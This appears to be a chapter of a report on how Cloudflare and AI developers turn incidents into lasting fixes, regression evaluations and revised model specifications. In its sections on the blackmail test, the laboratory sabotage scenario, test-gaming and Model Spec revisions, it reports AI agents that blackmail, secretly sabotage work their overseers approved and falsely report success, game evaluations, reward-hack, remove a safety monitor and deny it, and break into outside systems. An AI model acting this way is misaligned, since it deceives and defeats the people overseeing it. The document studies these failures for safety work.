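Nobody could have expected Cloudflare to rebuild its configuration system in the 17 days between the outages, but it could have restricted changes in the meantime. After the second outage, it locked down all changes to its network until it had better controls. If it had done this after the first, the change that caused the second would probably not have gone out to every server at once. A lockdown does slow responses to security threats, and the December change was part of such a response. But the step that caused the damage was turning off an internal tool, which looked too harmless to need caution.

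### What Cloudflare changed afterwards

Unlike the AI developers' accounts, Cloudflare's December 19 plan set a deadline, the end of the first quarter of 2026, and gave the work priority over everything else at the company. Cloudflare already released software updates first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, with automatic rollback. It would now release configuration changes the same way.

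The work caused an outage before it was finished. On February 20, 2026, Cloudflare accidentally withdrew about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks of internet addresses that customers had brought to its network, and repairs took just over six hours. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) traces the outage to a new program that replaced a risky manual task, as the plan required. The program was supposed to request only the address blocks awaiting deletion, but it left the setting that selected them empty. The server treated this as a request for all blocks, and the program began to delete them. Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would take but not a program acting without a customer's request. The planned system for quick rollback was not yet in use.

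An empty filter that selected everything also erased Google's satellites, in a case Google had published for other engineers to learn from. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) pointed out that a system intended to improve reliability had contributed to the incident. A corrective action is itself a change to the system and can fail like any other. At Cloudflare, the cleanup program worked through the blocks gradually, and an engineer stopped it with about three quarters of them untouched.

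Cloudflare announced in Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), dated May 1, that it had finished, apparently a few weeks past its deadline. Cloudflare reports three kinds of change that bear on the two outages:

- A new internal system, Snapstone, releases configuration in stages, watches for errors and rolls back automatically. Cloudflare says that "in most cases" its internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly.
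- If a server receives a file it cannot read, it keeps using the old one. Without an old file, it lets traffic through with reduced functionality where that is better than blocking it.
- A set of mandatory engineering rules, the Codex, applies to all of Cloudflare's code. One rule bans the shortcut that turned the oversized file into a crash in November. Each rule links to a document that explains the reason for it.

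Cloudflare describes the aim of the Codex as "institutional memory that enforces itself". That is a little generous, because an AI reviewer flags code that may break a rule and a person then has to look at it. In the ranking of fixes, the Codex belongs somewhere between a checklist and an automated test. Linking each rule to its reason may matter as much as the enforcement, since a later engineer can then see what she would lose by removing the rule.

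Cloudflare says the completed work would have prevented both global outages, which is plausible given the design but is the company's own judgment. About a month later, Tech Times reported, a fault in how Cloudflare bundled certain security certificates stopped some visitors from connecting to websites. Cloudflare resolved it on June 3, but the same class of fault recurred on June 5. This problem was much smaller and may be unrelated to configuration rollout, but it recurred just after Cloudflare had spent months working to prevent repeat failures.

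### What changes when the fix is inside a model

A correction to a program stays there until someone removes it, and the removal leaves a record that reviewers can read. Rewriting the whole program is riskier, and is the closest ordinary software comes to a new model generation. Cloudflare was moving customers to a rewritten version of its core software during both outages. The new version did not have the December bug because its programming language rules out that type of error. In November, however, the new version returned errors to visitors, while the old one kept traffic moving but gave it wrong bot scores. Engineers could still identify the line that failed in each version.

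When a developer uses post-training to make a model flatter less, flattering answers become less likely across a wide range of conversations, but nobody can point to the place in the model that holds the fix, as they could point to a line of code. The next training run includes the fix only if someone supplies the right examples and reward signals again and nothing else in the training outweighs them. Anthropic left out one dataset by mistake, with no deleted line of code to alert a reviewer, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 complied with harmful system prompts that its predecessors had mostly refused.

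Testing a model is also harder. The satellite test gives the same result every time it runs on the same code, but a model can answer the same question well 999 times and badly once. A test of 200 answers would miss a fault that rare about 82% of the time (0.999²⁰⁰), so developers who build tests from AI incidents have to decide how rare a failure must be before they call it fixed.

Software engineering's methods carry over much better to the controls around a model. A system prompt, for example, is a form of configuration, and Anthropic promised in April 2026 to roll out riskier changes gradually, which is much the same remedy as Cloudflare's. The most durable fixes in the ranking can also be built outside the model. Larkfield, the company whose agent refunded customers twice, could make its own software reject a second refund for the same order, even if the model requested one. That check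 would keep working after a change of model and, unlike the payment provider's check, after a change of payment provider.

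## Turning AI incidents into standing regression evaluations

Larkfield can block a second refund with ordinary code because a refund is a single, recognizable action. Flattery and threats worded as friendly advice are harder for code to recognize. To guard against such faults, a developer has to recreate the situation many times for each new model and grade its responses. Because the responses vary from run to run, the result is only an estimate of how often the model fails.

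### From one bad answer to a test

Suppose a developer starts with ChatGPT's praise for the soggy cereal cafe. Staff save the conversation and everything else the model received, including the system prompt, any memory of earlier chats and the settings. They remove the answer and have the same model write 200 new ones. If the flattery never reappears, the record is probably missing some of the context. If it reappears in, say, 60 answers, they run the conversation on an older version that did not have the fault. As in software testing, if both versions get the same score, the test doesn't detect the fault. This comparison is possible only if the developer has kept the withdrawn model in working order.

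One conversation makes a poor test, because a later model can learn to be frank about the cereal business plan and still flatter users in other situations. So the team adds related scenarios, including other weak business plans, a user who wants to stop taking a medicine, and long chats in which the user keeps pressing for agreement. The test also needs good plans, or a model that criticizes every idea will pass.

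*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) shows the value of variety. The researchers had AI agents repair known faults in other models. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, they disguised harmful requests by adding a string of text at the end, using a role-play persona or rewording the request. When the agents worked against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. The researchers also hid one benchmark for each fault from the agents. A developer can likewise withhold part of the family from whoever trains the model.

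The team also has to choose a grader. A short program can count refunds, but judging flattery takes a person or, for thousands of answers, another language model with written instructions. To measure the grader's errors, people label a sample of the same answers and count the bad ones it missed and the good ones it flagged. Suppose a model flatters badly in 1 answer out of 1,000, and the grader misses a fifth of those answers and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. In 3,000 answers it will flag about 32, only two or three of them correctly. The raw count would be about ten times too high, so people have to read the flagged answers before anyone relies on it.

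The team should set the threshold before it sees any results, because afterwards people can easily find reasons why a bad score doesn't count. For a severe failure, the threshold may be zero failures. For a common one such as flattery, a workable rule is that the new model may not do worse than the old one by more than chance would explain. The team then runs the test on every candidate model, with the system prompt and tools that users will get.

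### What a pass shows

If a model fails in a share p of runs and the runs are independent, it gets through one run with probability 1 − p and through n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| True failure rate | 200 runs | 3,000 runs | 30,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 87% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 95% | nearly 100% |
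| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 14% |

A test of 3,000 runs has about a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs, but only about a 26% chance of catching one that occurs once in 10,000. In a product that handles a million conversations like those tested each day, the rarer failure would still produce about 100 bad answers a day. As a rule of thumb, a team needs about 3/p runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs with probability p. If it sees none in 3,000 runs, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

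The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, which they often aren't. A team may reach 3,000 runs by repeating 100 scenarios 30 times each. If the fault appears every time in one scenario out of 1,000 and never in the others, repetition adds nothing, and the chance of catching the fault is about 10% instead of 95%. Adding new scenarios usually helps more than rerunning old ones.

A pass is also weaker evidence when a team tests repeatedly. A model with a 1-in-1,000 fault has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. If a team tries ten equally faulty candidates, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. Chen and colleagues saw AI agents exploit this. Their monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 proposed methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Human teams close to a launch date face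 the same temptation. Testing the winning candidate again on fresh scenarios removes most of the advantage of repeated attempts.

### Finding failures in real conversations

A team can only build a regression evaluation for a failure it knows about. OpenAI recognized GPT-4o's flattery after the launch, partly through users' complaints, and has since developed ways to search for faults itself. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes one, in which reasoning models read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it and look for those where the user's mood worsens. The models then judge whether ChatGPT caused this and group the cases into themes.

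Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's model specification. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete some data, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted whole rows, without asking what the user meant or making a backup. In another, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. The method depends on a capable grader. GPT-5 was better at finding real problems without false alarms than the earlier o3, which was better than the still older o1. Sheahan considers o1 too weak for the job.

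This search is poorly suited to finding flattery, however, because people who enjoy being flattered do not get upset, and users in the A/B test liked the April 2025 update. It might have found people whom ChatGPT had made angrier or more anxious, but it would probably have missed many whom it had merely praised.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to test a model before release without relying on users' reactions. OpenAI takes recent conversations, strips out identifying details, removes the old model's answer and has the candidate model write a new one. Graders count known faults and search for new ones. After release, OpenAI measures the same faults in real use and compares their rates with its forecast.

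OpenAI applied this to about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It registered forecasts for 20 kinds of undesired behavior in advance for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and made its forecasts for earlier models in retrospect. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. For faults whose rates changed substantially between models, the forecasts were still much more accurate than forecasts based on the deliberately difficult prompts that OpenAI uses for its launch decisions. Comparing the forecast with what happened is also a way to check that a control works, the step Dutch safety professionals most often named as the bottleneck in their organizations.

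The method would have caught one new fault before release: GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and says it was the only new kind of misbehavior it found in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. This test was retrospective, though, so it does not show that OpenAI would have acted on the warning.

Replaying conversations also preserves lessons well. Developers keep a grader for each known fault and apply it to conversations that change with what people ask, so nobody has to remember to write new scenarios about topics such as business plans.

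OpenAI does not expect the method to measure faults rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and old conversations cannot show how people will use a new tool. Some graders need to read the model's chain of thought, which may be less informative in future models. OpenAI has extended the method to coding agents by having another model imitate the agents' tools. But OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a long-running model still failed in July 2026 in ways that existing tests had missed. The company built new evaluations from those failures.

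This is harder for outsiders because users' conversations are private. OpenAI tried its method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data, but it is still useful to an auditor who has nothing else.

### Automated audits and automated repair

Anthropic's main audit relies on invented conversations, according to its *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays the user and simulates the environment. It writes the system prompt, offers tools, makes up their results, and can rewind a conversation to try a different approach. For Haiku 4.5, this produced 830 transcripts, and Sonnet 4.5 graded each on 18 criteria.

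Several criteria match faults from earlier models. One is sycophancy, which Anthropic defines as excessive praise or approval of bad ideas. Another is compliance with harmful system prompts, a fault that early versions of Claude Opus 4 had when Anthropic left out a dataset. The Claude Sonnet 5 system card reports a minor regression on this criterion since Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic would probably not have noticed the change without a standing test.

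Developers respond to test findings in different ways. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 responded somewhat worse than earlier models to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. It addressed most of the problem by changing its own app's system prompt and said it was working on a training fix for future models. Until then, the fix depends on that prompt, and other companies that build products on these models write their own.

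Fixing faults in the model itself may be getting easier. Chen and colleagues assigned teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents to fix ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and jailbreaks, with each team working on one fault in a small open model. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip and received a score on three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions, and methods that damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

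The leading method for each of the ten faults beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outscored the best proposals from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers submitted ideas. That comparison favors the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score.

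A smaller experiment is more relevant to a developer that has to apply old fixes to every new generation of models. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours repairing an early version of Opus 4.8, using about 2,400 training examples. The repaired model scored 65% on an audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the early version had already received some safety training, and the audit covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether such gains last through extensive later training on other tasks, which might well undo a fix.

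The agents need a benchmark to work against, so they can repair a fault only after someone has turned it into a test. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would generate a realistic test from a few transcripts of a new failure. If repair becomes easy, turning incidents into good tests will be the slow part.

### Sycophancy after GPT-4o

Anthropic has kept testing for sycophancy across several generations of models, including in the release assessments for Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 5. The results have mostly gotten better, and Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" on sycophancy compared with Sonnet 4.6.

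Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were less positive and less emotive than earlier Claude models, which Anthropic attributes at least partly to its efforts against sycophancy. Sonnet 5 gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, meaning discouraging, dismissive or moralizing ones. OpenAI seems to have had a similar problem. When Sheahan's graders compared ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o but more often had problems with tone, which fits users' complaints that it was less warm. Developers who test for flattery therefore also need to test for coldness, or each new model may overcorrect for the last one.

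It is much harder to say how far sycophancy has fallen since GPT-4o. Anthropic averages each audit score over all its scenarios, including many that have nothing to do with sycophancy, and warns that the absolute numbers are not generally informative. The scores can be used to compare models that went through the same audit, but they don't show how a model that scored better than Sonnet 4.6 compares with the GPT-4o of April 2025.

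Researchers also use "sycophancy" for different things. Chen and colleagues count it as sycophancy when a model gives up a true answer because the user believes something else. GPT-4o's best-known failure was praising bad ideas, and a model could improve on one problem without improving on the other. Chen and colleagues' experiments give some reason to expect this, since one training method did at least as well as the usual ones on the sycophancy benchmarks but worse in open-ended audits. In partial reruns on a small model, the full system of agents closed only 23% to 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. On that evidence, sycophancy can be measured and reduced but is far from solved, at least in small models.

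### The blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic published a set of experiments on what it called agentic misalignment. In the best-known experiment, an AI agent with access to a fictional company's email learns that an executive named Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes threatened to expose him. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test.

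*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer account of what removed the behavior. Anthropic first had to find the cause. Training might have rewarded the behavior by accident, but it became less common during reinforcement learning, which counts against that explanation. The researchers now think the main cause was that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, so it had learned little about how to behave as an agent. They think it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about hostile machines. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

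The researchers then compared several remedies. Most of their results are averages for Claude Sonnet 4 over three scenarios, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

| Training data | Misbehavior rate |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| About 10,000 test-like scenarios in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model also explains its values | about 3% |
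| The same approach with about three times as much data | about 1% |

In the most useful dataset, which looked nothing like the test, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. Training on it matched the improvement from the largest set of test-like scenarios with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. In a separate experiment, documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

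Training on the test lowered the measured rate of misbehavior without improving results on the broader audit. Anthropic did this for only two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training. Since Opus 4.5, Anthropic has used the broader methods on every model and kept test-like scenarios out of training.

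The claim of a perfect record since Haiku 4.5 therefore needs qualifying. When Anthropic released that model in October 2025, it did not report full results for these scenarios, because the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic reported only that the model's behavior was nearly perfect, with a few edge cases. Those cases may have come from the scenarios that did not involve blackmail, in which case the two statements agree. But Anthropic did not trust the result at the time. The evidence is better for Opus 4.5 and later models, which had not trained on similar scenarios.

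Even so, this is the best-documented case of an AI developer carrying a lesson across model generations. Anthropic diagnosed the cause, compared remedies, added the successful ones to its training data and kept running the test. In a smaller experiment, the improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless. However, almost all the evidence comes from Anthropic, and a score of zero on this test is a poor guide to how a model behaves in other situations.

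Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for such situations in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one scenario, managers at a research laboratory have overruled an AI agent's objection to an experiment on another model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported success. None of the Claude models secretly sabotaged the work, but Opus 4.6 interfered openly in 13 of 20 runs and Opus 4.8 in five. These models scored perfectly on the blackmail test but still overrode the people in charge when the dispute was about something else.

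The scenario was new, but 20 runs is a small sample. A model that secretly sabotages the work in 14% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of showing no sabotage in 20. Lynch and colleagues also adjusted the scenario while trying it on particular models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5, and warn against ranking models by the results.

### How tests wear out

The blackmail scenarios may also be familiar to newer models. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models originally trained before Anthropic published the scenarios, so that those models could not have read about them.

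A model can also recognize a test it has never seen, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In Anthropic's audit of Haiku 4.5, the model clearly voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 9% of transcripts, more than three times the rate for Opus 4.1. Anthropic had filtered out unrealistic scenarios for this audit, and in an earlier version without the filter, the rate was more than seven times that of Opus 4.1. Sonnet 5 voices such suspicions significantly more often than its predecessors, and its internal activity seems largely to distinguish tests from real use. Mythos 5 does not always voice its awareness, so counting its remarks underestimates how often it is aware.

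It is unclear how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behavior. Anthropic has seen only modest effects in Sonnet 5. Suspicion also doesn't necessarily make a model behave better. Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a test in 12 of the 20 laboratory runs, yet it secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight. Still, a model may behave well only because it suspects a test, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. For this reason, Anthropic did not find Haiku 4.5's good blackmail results reassuring, although bad results would have worried it.

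Developers have tried several ways to deal with models recognizing that they are being tested. Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested while evaluating it for agentic misalignment, deception and sycophancy. OpenAI's replayed conversations avoid much of the problem. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of those from traditional evaluations.

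Tests can also be too narrow from the start. Reward hacking means satisfying the letter of a task by a shortcut, for example with code that works only for the examples the model can see. Anthropic built a regression evaluation from coding problems on which earlier Claude models had often done this. It also gives its models impossible tasks and counts how often they cheat instead of giving up. The Haiku 4.5 system card has results for both:

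| Model | Problems on which earlier models cheated | Impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 16% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 14% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 30% |

Part of Sonnet 4.5's lead in the first column, where it appears to have almost stopped cheating, comes from how Anthropic chose the problems. Anthropic picked ones that the older models had handled badly, so those models were bound to look worse than on a random selection. The problems also came from Anthropic's training tasks, so newer models may have had practice with similar ones.

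Saturation, when nearly every model gets a perfect score, matters less for a regression evaluation than for a benchmark. A saturated benchmark can't separate good models from better ones, and Anthropic wrote harder safety tests for Opus 4.6 because the old ones were nearing that point. A regression evaluation is supposed to show perfect scores for years until a fault returns. If it takes few resources to run, it is worth keeping as long as the old faulty model still fails it and the product still has the feature it tests. If new models recognize the scenarios, the team should rewrite them and check that the faulty model still fails.

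Teams have good reason to switch to newer models as graders, since they grade better, but a stricter grader can make an unchanged model look worse, and a more lenient one can hide a fault that has returned. The team can separate the effect of the new grader from changes in the model by having both graders score the same old answers. This takes little work if the team kept the answers.

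## Revisions of model specifications and constitutions

A grader that looks for flattery needs a description of flattery and of the behavior that should replace it. OpenAI publishes such descriptions in its Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes them in its constitution for Claude. If an incident shows that a description was wrong or incomplete, the company can revise it, and anyone can compare the new version with the old.

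### From the first drafts to the versions of 2026

OpenAI published the first draft of the Model Spec on May 8, 2024. According to *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), it drew partly on documents that staff already used. When it released the second version on February 12, 2025, OpenAI gave up its copyright and put the source files on GitHub. It said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would no longer write a blog post for every revision. Further versions followed on April 11, September 12, October 27 and December 18, 2025, and on August 18 and October 29, 2026.

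Most of the Spec consists of rules, each with an authority level that determines who can override it. Neither users nor developers can override the hard rules, such as those against helping someone build a bomb. Truthfulness is a default that a user can change only with an explicit instruction, while the model may adapt its tone to the context. Many rules come with a short sample conversation that shows an acceptable and an unacceptable answer. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the unacceptable answer begins by demanding an ethical justification. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and people from several departments approve the result. The rules usually describe behavior that is at most three months ahead of current models.

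Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of short principles, some of them based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In training, a model criticized and rewrote its own answers using a principle, and later judged which of two answers followed the principles better. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long essay, written mainly for Claude, about how Claude should weigh safety, ethics and helpfulness and why. The essay also contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping anyone create weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Because Anthropic rewrote the whole text, readers can't trace a principle line by line from the old version to the new one.

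OpenAI writes its Model Spec mainly for human readers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes the Spec as rules of action and says Anthropic's constitution emphasizes character.

### Six revisions and the incidents behind them

OpenAI says that most revisions of the Spec come from public feedback, problems that staff find in development, changes in company policy, or new products. Incidents can lead to revisions through the first two. The table lists six revisions and the reasons OpenAI gave at the time in its *Model Release Notes*. The reason for the last one comes from a copy of the notes in *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that collects software announcements.

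| Date and subject | Before | After | OpenAI's reason | Link to an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 12, 2025: agents' authority | No separate principles for agents | Agents act only within a scope the user has agreed to, and limit and disclose irreversible actions | Release of ChatGPT Agent and related research | None |
| Sept. 12, 2025: the company's aims | No such section | "No other objectives": answers serve the user's benefit, not revenue or unhelpful time on the site | General clarification | Inferred, weak: GPT-4o update |
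| Oct. 27, 2025: users in distress | Section on self-harm | The section also covers delusions and mania | Supporting users' well-being | Inferred, strong: GPT-4o update and reported delusions |
| Oct. 27, 2025: emotional reliance | No such section | Rule against language that could isolate users or make them depend on the model | Supporting users' well-being | Inferred, strong: the same |
| Dec. 18, 2025: minors | Safety rules for all users | Added principles for ages 13 to 17, including early intervention and contact with trusted adults | Writing down how OpenAI designs for teenagers | Inferred, moderate: a lawsuit over a teenager's death |
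| Oct. 29, 2026: actions during tests | Rule on side effects without this statement | The model treats side effects as real even if the task looks like a test | Better judgment in unfamiliar situations | Inferred, strong: Hugging Face break-in |

OpenAI does not mention an incident in any of these entries, so every link in the last column is an inference from timing and content.

The October 2025 revisions are among the safest to link to an earlier lesson, because OpenAI had nearly stated the connection in May. Its postmortem on GPT-4o said that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and promised to make this use a larger part of its safety work. Georgetown Law's July 2025 brief illustrates the risk with newspaper reports that ChatGPT had encouraged one man's belief that he was living in a false reality, and had told him to give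 up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication and take more ketamine. Under the new wording, the model should acknowledge such a person's feelings without reinforcing the belief.

On October 3, OpenAI began releasing a version of GPT-5 Instant that it had trained to recognize distress, the behavior this clause describes. It added the clause to the Spec more than three weeks later.

The principles for minors came less than four months after OpenAI was sued by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had a reason not to mention any connection, since a company defending itself in court is unlikely to write that a death exposed a gap in its rules. The top of the October 2025 version also lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among the company's aims (OpenAI, 2025).

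The link for "No other objectives" is much weaker. OpenAI had chosen the April 2025 version of GPT-4o partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily, and this section appeared in the first revision after the rollback. But people had long accused technology companies of maximizing time on their sites, and OpenAI may have been responding to that criticism instead.

The October 2026 statement about tests is so specific that it was probably prompted by an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under the rule, which Mowshowitz quotes, a model that suspects it is in a simulation or a test must still act as if its side effects were real, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. He finds it odd that the rule covers only side effects, since an agent's direct effects are just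 as real.

CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* mentions the break-in as background to the rewrite, but doesn't present it as OpenAI's reason. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* opens with the general reason that smarter models take more consequential actions. The rewrite also adds a section on supporting human oversight and correction. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, a week before the rewrite, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The new section addresses the same subject, but OpenAI may have known of the case, or written the section, well before the disclosure.

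It is hard even to guess which incidents, if any, prompted most of the other changes. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". It would cover the case where ChatGPT promised to work in the background and left a user waiting for hours, but also many others.

### The rule that was already there

When OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update on April 24, 2025, the current version of the Spec was less than two weeks old and explicitly discouraged sycophancy. According to the wording Georgetown Law quotes, the model should be "a firm sounding board" for users' ideas, not a sponge that gives out praise, and should offer constructive feedback when asked to critique their work. ChatGPT's praise for the soggy cereal cafe clearly broke this rule.

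A rule can affect a model's behavior by several routes:

- Staff write or select sample answers that follow the rule, and the model trains on them.
- Graders score answers against the rule during reinforcement learning.
- In a method called deliberative alignment, the developer trains the model to recall written policies and reason about them before it answers.
- Before release, evaluations and hands-on testers check the finished model against the rule.

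In April 2025 these routes failed in both training and testing. OpenAI had extensive tests for other parts of the Spec, such as which instructions take priority and how the model handles private information, but it had no deployment test for sycophancy. It also overruled the testers who sensed that something was wrong.

Better wording in the specification would not have helped, because the lesson of the sycophancy incident concerned tests, reward signals and who can stop a launch, none of which belongs in a description of good behavior. OpenAI does not mention sycophancy in its notes on the next revision, in September, so someone reading the changelog might wrongly conclude that the company had learned nothing from the incident.

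OpenAI's rule for agents had the same weakness. From September 2025, its agents were supposed to act only within an agreed scope, but ten months later some of them broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI gives four reasons why its models fall short of the Spec. Training may not have caught up with a new rule, or may accidentally teach the opposite of a rule. No training process can cover every situation. And a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. In the April 2025 update, training seems to have accidentally taught the wrong behavior, and OpenAI says it treats such cases as serious bugs.

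On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published the latest Spec and changed GPT-6 in ChatGPT to give people on its free and cheapest plans shorter, less flattering answers. The rule against sycophancy was by then at least a year and a half old.

### How closely models follow the text

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe OpenAI's own measurement of compliance with its Model Spec. They divided the parts of the Spec that concern text conversations into 225 clauses and wrote 596 short tests with help from GPT-5. In one test, a developer has set up a bot to always answer with a single haiku, and a user asks it for three. The right answer is one haiku. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times on a seven-point scale, and the answer counts as compliant if the median score is 6 or 7.

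| Model | Compliant answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The improvement since GPT-4o is larger than chance would explain, but part of it comes from OpenAI grading every model against recent rules, including some that it wrote after training the older models. From GPT-5 onward, the two-point changes within the Instant and Thinking lines are about what sampling noise would produce, so the test gives no good evidence of progress over that period.

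Guo and Wolfe's evaluation is also a poor tool for checking whether a particular lesson has survived, because it averages fewer than three tests per clause. A new model that ignored one clause completely would usually score less than half a percentage point lower. Guo and Wolfe call the view it gives "low-resolution" and point to OpenAI's more detailed tests on particular subjects. The prompts in their own evaluation are simple, everyday requests and leave out agents, which caused the most serious incidents of 2026.

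Outsiders can run such tests too, because the texts are public. *SpecEval* (2025) automatically turned developers' published rules into test cases and audited 16 models from six companies, with language models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's constitution, which was still the older list at the time, in 84% of cases on average. GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's rules. It did worse on avoiding political manipulation and on advice in regulated fields, while OpenAI's models did comparatively well at refusing without lecturing users. The two averages come from different documents, so they don't show which company is better at keeping its own rules.

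A model can also fail because its specification is flawed. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such flaws by giving twelve models from four companies scenarios in which two legitimate principles conflict. The models' answers diverged widely in more than 70,000 scenarios, and this divergence was a good sign of a problem in the specification. Some principles contradicted each other directly, and others were open to several interpretations.

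OpenAI tries to settle some conflicts in advance. For example, its rule against lying applies even where a white lie would be warmer, because such lies can amount to sycophancy. In the April version of its specification, OpenAI (2025) instructed the model to do nothing when rules of the highest level conflicted. This is usually safe for a chatbot, but stopping may be the most harmful choice for an agent halfway through moving a customer's files.

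### Rules or reasons

Suppose Larkfield, the company whose agent refunded customers twice, writes its lesson into a specification. It could write a rule, such as "Do not resend a refund request until the payment system confirms that the first one failed." Or it could give a reason, such as "Before repeating an action, consider whether it has already taken effect, because some actions are hard to undo."

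Larkfield can test the rule in an afternoon, and anyone who knows about the double refunds can guess where it came from. But if the same agent starts ordering replacement parts and a supplier's website is slow, the rule does not apply, and the customer may get two boilers. The reason covers that case too, but testers have to decide what counts as having considered the matter, and someone who joins Larkfield three years later may read the reason as a platitude and delete it to save space.

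OpenAI argues for rules partly on grounds of accountability. If "be helpful and safe" were the only instruction, the model would decide where to draw the line on a particular kind of request, and people could not debate it. A more intelligent model would not solve this problem, because people disagree about values in a way they don't about arithmetic. Rules also help when a model cannot see the user's circumstances. But OpenAI accepts that explicit rules will not capture everything that matters as its systems become more autonomous.

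Anthropic's main worry about narrow rules, according to its 2026 constitution, is that training Claude to follow them may also teach it something unintended. If Claude had to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even where this did not serve the person, it might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. After an incident, companies tend to write rigid rules about distress, since these are the quickest way to show that they have responded, and the same objection applies to those rules.

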